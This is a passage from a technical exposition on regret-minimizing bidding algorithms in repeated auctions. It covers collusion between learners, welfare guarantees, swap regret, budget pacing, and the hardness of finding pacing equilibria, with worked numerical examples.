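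In rock-paper-scissors the correlation does no harm, but in an auction it can cost the seller a lot. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, give an example of a first-price auction in which the item is worth 1 to both bidders. The two always make the same bid, which is equally likely to be 0, 0.46, 0.64 or 0.73, and a coin toss breaks the tie. Each bidder earns about 0.271 per round on average. With bids in whole hundredths, these are the best fixed bids against such a rival:

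| Fixed bid | Share of rounds won | Profit per win | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1/4 | 0.99 | 0.248 |
| 0.47 | 1/2 | 0.53 | 0.265 |
| 0.65 | 3/4 | 0.35 | 0.263 |
| 0.74 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.260 |

None of them reaches 0.271, so neither bidder has any regret. The seller earns about 0.46 per round, whereas competition would push the price close to 1 in a Nash equilibrium.

Some low-regret algorithms settle on this outcome. For example, two programs could each follow a fixed schedule of these bids as long as the other does, and switch to an ordinary low-regret algorithm if the other deviates. Low regret alone therefore doesn't rule out collusion.

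### At least half of the best possible value

The welfare of a round is the sum of the bidders' values for the bundles they win. Payments don't affect it because they only move money from the bidders to the seller. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis prove that no-envy bidders in simultaneous second-price auctions achieve at least half of the best possible welfare, apart from a term that becomes negligible over time.

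Let OPT be the highest possible welfare in one round, and let Sᵢ be the bundle that bidder i receives in the allocation that achieves it. The bidder doesn't know which bundle this is, but its no-envy guarantee covers every bundle. If no bidder falls short of its benchmark by more than E over T rounds, then

total payoff of bidder i ≥ T · vᵢ(Sᵢ) − (total of all past thresholds on the items in Sᵢ) − E.

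Bidder i's threshold on an item is never above the highest bid that anyone makes on it. The bundles Sᵢ don't overlap, so adding up the inequalities for all n bidders includes each item's highest bid at most once per round:

total payoff of all bidders ≥ T · OPT − (total of the highest bids on all items) − nE.

The next step needs the rule against overbidding. The winner of each item made the highest bid on it, and a bidder's bids on the items it wins never add up to more than their value to that bidder. The highest bids therefore add up to at most the total welfare W. The bidders' total payoff is also at most W, since they never pay less than zero. This gives

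W ≥ T · OPT − W − nE, and hence W ≥ (T · OPT − nE)/2.

For example, suppose five bidders use the no-envy version of FPL in the earlier 30-item example, so that each falls short by at most about 3.8 million over a million rounds. If OPT is 100 per round, total welfare is at least about 40 million out of a possible 100 million. Over 10,000 rounds, the same calculation gives no guarantee.

The bound of one half cannot be improved. Suppose two travellers each need one room. Room A is worth 100 to the first traveller and 50 to the second, and room B is worth 50 to the first and 100 to the second. The first bids 50 on B only, and the second bids 50 on A only. Each gets the less suitable room for free and gains 50. Winning the better room would cost 50 and also bring a gain of 50, so neither traveller has any regret. The welfare is 100, while the best possible is 200.

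If bidders can overbid, the welfare can be much lower. Suppose a bidder who values an item at 1 bids 100 every day, and a bidder who values it at 99 bids 0. The first wins it for free, and the second would have to pay 100 to win it, which is more than it is worth to them. Again neither has any regret, but the welfare is 1 out of a possible 99.

When bidders have XOS valuations, low regret against all fixed bids implies no envy, which guarantees at least half of the optimal total welfare. The guarantee falls to about 32% for advertisers who use the gradient method for coverage valuations.

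First-price auctions need no rule against overbidding. Tardos gives a short argument for a single item. Suppose the item is worth v to the bidder who values it most, and the winning bid in some round is p. If that bidder had bid v/2, it would have earned at least v/2 − p, whether it won or lost. With low regret, its total payoff over T rounds is therefore at least about T · v/2 minus the seller's revenue. The other bidders have total payoffs of at least about zero, because they could have bid 0. Adding the revenue to the payoffs gives a total welfare of at least about T · v/2, or half the maximum. The argument requires only low regret relative to bidding v/2, so the bidder never has to make that bid. The argument also works item by item in simultaneous auctions, and using a random bid in place of v/2 raises the guarantee to 63% of the maximum welfare.

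### When bidders come and go

The proof compares each bidder with a bundle that stays the same throughout. In a real market, bidders leave and new ones arrive, which changes the best allocation. *Learning and Efficiency in Games with Dynamic Population* (Lykouris, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies a market in which each bidder leaves with probability p after every round and a new bidder with arbitrary values takes its place.

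With 1,000 bidders and p = 1/10,000, a bidder stays for 10,000 rounds on average, but someone leaves about every ten rounds. If everyone had to start learning again after each change, they would never learn much. Replacing a single bidder can also change what everyone else gets in the best allocation. Suppose traveller 1 would accept room A or B, traveller 2 would accept B or C, and traveller 3 wants only C. They can have A, B and C respectively. If traveller 3 leaves and the newcomer wants only A, the best allocation moves traveller 1 to B and traveller 2 to C.

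Lykouris and colleagues instead compare the bidders with an allocation that is nearly as good as the best one but changes less often. In the example, travellers 1 and 2 could keep their rooms and the newcomer could go without one. When each room is worth either 0 or 1 to each traveller, this greedy approach fills at least half as many rooms as the best allocation. They also extend the approach to other values.

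The bidders also need low adaptive regret, meaning low regret over every long interval of rounds, not just over the whole run. The AdaNormalHedge algorithm has regret of at most 2√(L · ln(Nt)) over any L consecutive rounds ending by round t, where N is the number of actions and losses lie between 0 and 1. With 1,000 actions and a million rounds so far, a bidder who stays for 10,000 rounds has regret of at most about 910, or 0.09 per round.

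For unit-demand bidders, the guarantee is close to a quarter of the optimal welfare. The stable allocation loses up to half, and the bidding loses up to half of what remains. How much turnover the result allows depends on the range of the bidders' values, but not on the number of bidders or items. In large markets with many copies of each item, the guaranteed share rises to nearly half, even if a fraction of bidders as high as one over a power of log n changes each round. This large-market result covers gross-substitutes valuations, for which raising the price of one item never reduces demand for another.

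### Learners in a single-item auction

We can infer little about prices from the welfare results. Kolumbus and Nisan study what two bidders pay when both use Hedge in a repeated second-price auction with a fixed set of possible bids. Suppose the item is worth 1 to one bidder and 0.5 to the other. We might expect both to learn to bid their values, so that the first wins and pays 0.5.

The first bidder does win almost every time, but in the simulation it pays only about 0.27 on average. It soon learns to bid above 0.5. From then on, the second bidder loses and earns 0 whatever it bids, so it has no reason to raise its bids, and they stay spread over the whole range from 0 to 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that for any two different values, the bidder with the higher value always wins in the long run, at an average price below the other bidder's value. In simulations, they found similar behaviour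 with FPL.

This gives people a reason to misreport their values to their own software. Someone who values the item at 0.4 always loses to a rival with a value of 0.5. If they entered a value of 1 instead, they would win almost every time and pay about 0.27, gaining about 0.13 per auction.

In first-price auctions, the bidder with the higher value keeps trying to pay less. If its bid drops below the other bidder's value, the other bidder can win at a profit and starts to compete again. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based learners converge to any single distribution of bids, the one with the higher value wins almost every time and pays about the other's value. People then have no long-run reason to misreport their values to their software.

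Collusion can return when there is more than one prize. Kolumbus and Nisan simulated a first-price auction in which two bidders with equal values competed for two advertising slots, the second with half as many clicks as the first. Their bids kept rising and falling together without converging. The seller got about 31% of the total value, compared with 33% in the Nash equilibrium. If both users choose strategically what value to enter into their bidding software, the seller's share falls to 11%.

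The theorem on single-item first-price auctions leaves open whether play converges. Later results for mean-based learners depend on how many bidders share the highest value. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) removes this condition for a different algorithm, online gradient ascent. This algorithm applies the gradient steps and projections described earlier to the probabilities a bidder assigns to possible bids.

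Suppose values and bids are whole numbers and the bidders with the two highest values, v₁ and v₂, use gradient ascent. The other bidders may bid anything below their values. In the long run, average welfare is at least v₁ − 2 and average revenue is at least v₂ − 2. If v₁ is greater than v₂ + 2, average welfare converges to v₁ and average revenue to v₂. With values of 100 and 60, the seller earns an average of 60 in the long run. The proof rules out low bids one at a time by showing that the bidders make each of them in a vanishing share of rounds. Low external regret is not enough for this proof, because the bidders in the example with four pairs of bids also have it.

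### Swap regret and the time it takes

The bidders in that example could have done better by changing only one of their bids. Whenever a bidder was about to bid 0, it could have bid 0.01 and won every time instead of half the time. This would have raised its average payoff by about 0.12 per round. Swap regret measures such gains. If u(b, t) is the payoff from bid b in round t and bₜ is the actual bid, the swap regret is

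max over δ of Σₜ [u(δ(bₜ), t) − u(bₜ, t)],

where δ is any rule that replaces each bid with a bid of the bidder's choice. External regret allows only rules that replace all bids with the same one.

When all the bidders have low swap regret, their joint play approaches the smaller set of correlated equilibria. In a first-price auction, every correlated equilibrium gives the seller about the second-highest value. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, show how long this takes. If values lie between 0 and 1, bids are multiples of 1/k, and each bidder's swap regret is of order √(kT), then after about k⁵/ε² rounds the average revenue is at least

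v₂ − 3/k − (a term of order ε).

With bids in hundredths and ε = 0.01, k⁵/ε² is 10¹⁴ auctions, which would take more than 3,000 years even at one per millisecond. If two bidders both use an algorithm whose swap regret hardly grows when the others use it too, the number of auctions falls to about k²n/ε, or two million, which takes about half an hour at the same rate. Both figures ignore constants, and the second also ignores logarithms. In Ipsen and Skoulakis's experiments, even the slower method converged faster than their bound suggests.

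### Budgets and pacing

So far the bidders could spend as much as they liked. Advertisers often have a total budget, or a return target that requires the total value of what they buy to be at least r times what they pay. Bidders usually meet such limits by pacing, which means multiplying each item's value by a number α, the pacing multiplier, and bidding the result.

For example, suppose a bidder with a budget of 7 enters three second-price auctions for items worth 10 each, with thresholds of 2, 5 and 8. With a multiplier of α = 0.6, it bids 6 on each item, wins the two cheapest and spends exactly 7. In general, a bidder with a budget wants the items that give the most value for the money, and bidding a fixed multiple of each item's value wins exactly those. Yang and colleagues note that pacing is optimal up to the value of a single item.

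But the right multiplier depends on future prices. Suppose a bidder has a budget of 1,500 for 9,000 auctions of an item worth 1. The threshold is 0.5 for the first 3,000 rounds. For the other 6,000, it is either 1, which leaves no profit, or 0.25. If it rises to 1, a fixed bid of 0.6 would have made a profit of 1,500. If it falls to 0.25, a fixed bid of 0.3 would have made 4,500. Each bid would have spent the whole budget.

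| Spent in the first 3,000 rounds | Regret if the threshold rises | Regret if it falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 3,000 |

The bidder has to decide how much to spend before it knows which of the two cases it faces. Whatever it decides, its regret is at least 1,000 in one of them. If the budget grows in proportion to the length of the run, T, this lower bound is T/9. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret to a bidder with a budget who faces arbitrary rivals.

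If the items and the competing bids are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a pacing bidder can have low regret. When everyone uses pacing software, the items may still be random, but the competing bids depend on how the other programs adjust their multipliers.

### Unsteady multipliers imply regret

Without budgets, each bidder can guarantee itself low regret, so all bidders can have low regret at the same time. With budgets, this reasoning fails, and Yang and colleagues ask whether some pacing method could still give everyone low regret.

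The first step is to show that a bidder whose multiplier keeps changing has high regret. Suppose all items are worth 1 and the bidder alternates between α = 0.8 and α = 0.4. It sometimes pays 0.7 for an item and at other times passes up one that costs 0.5. With a steady multiplier, it could have bought the cheaper item instead and saved the difference.

To make this precise, write μ = 1/α − 1, which is zero when the bidder bids its full value and rises as it bids less. Let ρ be the budget per round, and define

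Dₜ(μ) = μρ + the maximum of (profit − μ × payment),

where the maximum is over which of the round's items to win. For any μ of 0 or more, the sum of Dₜ(μ) over all rounds is at least the best profit possible within the budget. At the best value μ*, it exceeds that profit by at most the value of one item.

A bidder who paces with μₜ wins exactly the items that attain the maximum. If its profit is fₜ and its payment is cₜ, then Dₜ(μₜ) = fₜ + μₜ(ρ − cₜ), and the slope of Dₜ at that point is ρ − cₜ. Now suppose that Dₜ curves upwards enough to lie above this tangent by at least σ/2 times the squared distance from μₜ. Then

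Dₜ(μ*) ≥ fₜ + μ*(ρ − cₜ) + (σ/2)(μₜ − μ*)².

Adding this up over all rounds gives

regret ≥ (σ/2) · Σₜ (μₜ − μ*)² + μ* × (unspent budget) − (the value of one item).

The middle term is nonnegative if the bidder stays within its budget. The sum of squares is smallest when μ* equals the average of the μₜ, so the regret grows at least in proportion to T if the multipliers keep fluctuating. With α alternating between 0.4 and 0.8, μ alternates between 1.5 and 0.25, and the first term is at least about 0.2σ per round. An advertising platform could therefore treat fluctuations in a customer's multiplier as a simple warning sign of regret. A steady multiplier doesn't guarantee low regret, because it can stay at the wrong value.

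### Why the whole market may be stuck

If every bidder has low regret and stays within its budget, the bound implies that all the multipliers are nearly constant and that no one bids well below value while leaving much of its budget unspent. The average multipliers then form an approximate pacing equilibrium, a set of fixed multipliers that keeps every bidder within its budget without lowering anyone's bids more than necessary. Such an equilibrium always exists, but finding one is PPAD-hard, like finding a Nash equilibrium. A fast bidding method that gave every bidder low regret would therefore also solve this problem quickly.

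This argument underlies the earlier hardness result for groups of bidders with budgets. Yang and colleagues show that, unless randomised algorithms can solve PPAD-hard problems in polynomial time, every polynomial-time method fails in some market with n bidders: for any ε between 0 and 1, some bidder's expected regret or overspending exceeds T/(Cn^ε), where C is a constant. They prove the same for bidders who maximise total value subject to a return target.

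The proof requires the curvature σ to be positive, which it isn't if bidders have only a few possible values. Yang and colleagues therefore add a small share of items that two randomly chosen bidders value at random amounts. They first treat each round as selling a little of every kind of item, then show that selling one random item per round changes the regret by only about √T.

The result holds even if a single platform sets all the multipliers, so better coordination wouldn't help. But it applies only when the number of rounds is polynomial in the number of bidders. With exponentially many rounds, the bidders would have time to find an equilibrium by brute force. It is also a worst-case result, and some markets have equilibria that are easy to find.

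### Three bidders going in circles

Common pacing algorithms can miss even an easy equilibrium. Yang and colleagues simulated a market with three bidders and three equally common kinds of item, using an example from earlier work by Paes Leme and colleagues. The values vary randomly around these averages:

| | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Item B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
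| Item C | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Each item usually goes to the bidder who values it most, at a price set by the other interested bidder. If bidder 1 raises its multiplier, bidder 2 pays more for item B and has to bid less. This makes item C cheaper for bidder 3, who then bids more and raises the price of item A for bidder 1. Bidder 1 then lowers its multiplier, and the same changes happen in reverse.

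The simulations used two versions of mirror descent and a controller that raises the multiplier when spending is below the budget per round and lowers it when spending is above. In every case, the multipliers cycled and the bidders' regret grew in proportion to T. This happened with budgets and with return targets, including when the learning rate for mirror descent was proportional to 1/√T, the usual choice for low regret.

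Yet steady bidding would work well here. If the values were exactly those in the table and each budget were 0.08 per round, all three bidders could use a multiplier of 0.72. Each would win its favourite item in a third of the rounds, pay 0.24 each time and spend exactly its budget, with no regret. The cycling therefore comes from the algorithms, not from the hardness of the market.

### What the group can still achieve

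Although individual bidders may have high regret, the group can still do fairly well. When bidders have budgets, researchers usually measure this by liquid welfare, which counts each bidder's total value only up to its budget. Yang and colleagues cite Gaitonde and colleagues' result that liquid welfare is at least half of the best possible if all bidders use a gradient-based pacing method, whether or not the multipliers converge. Lucier and colleagues extended this to bidders who have both budgets and return targets.

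These results depend on the pacing method, because low regret alone guarantees nothing for liquid welfare in second-price auctions. Tardos gives an example in which an item is worth 1 to two bidders in every round. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, and the first bidder has a budget of 10,000 and always bids 0, while the second has a budget of 100 and always bids 1. The second bidder wins every item for free, and the first could have won only by paying the item's full value of 1, so neither has any regret. Liquid welfare is 100, out of a possible 10,000.

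The first bidder would have done much better by bidding 0.99. Its rival would have paid 0.99 per item and run out of money after about 100 rounds, leaving almost all the other items to the first bidder for free. External regret does not measure this gain because it does not account for how a bid in one round affects what a rival can afford in later rounds.

In first-price auctions, the rival would have to pay its bid of 1 and would soon run out of money. Tardos and Fikioris prove that if every bidder does as well as it would have with its best fixed multiplier, liquid welfare is at least about 41% of the best possible. But a bidder with a budget can't guarantee this against arbitrary rivals. Tardos and Fikioris's algorithm guarantees only a fraction B/T of what the best fixed multiplier would have earned, where B is the budget and values are at most 1. The welfare guarantee weakens as that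 fraction falls.
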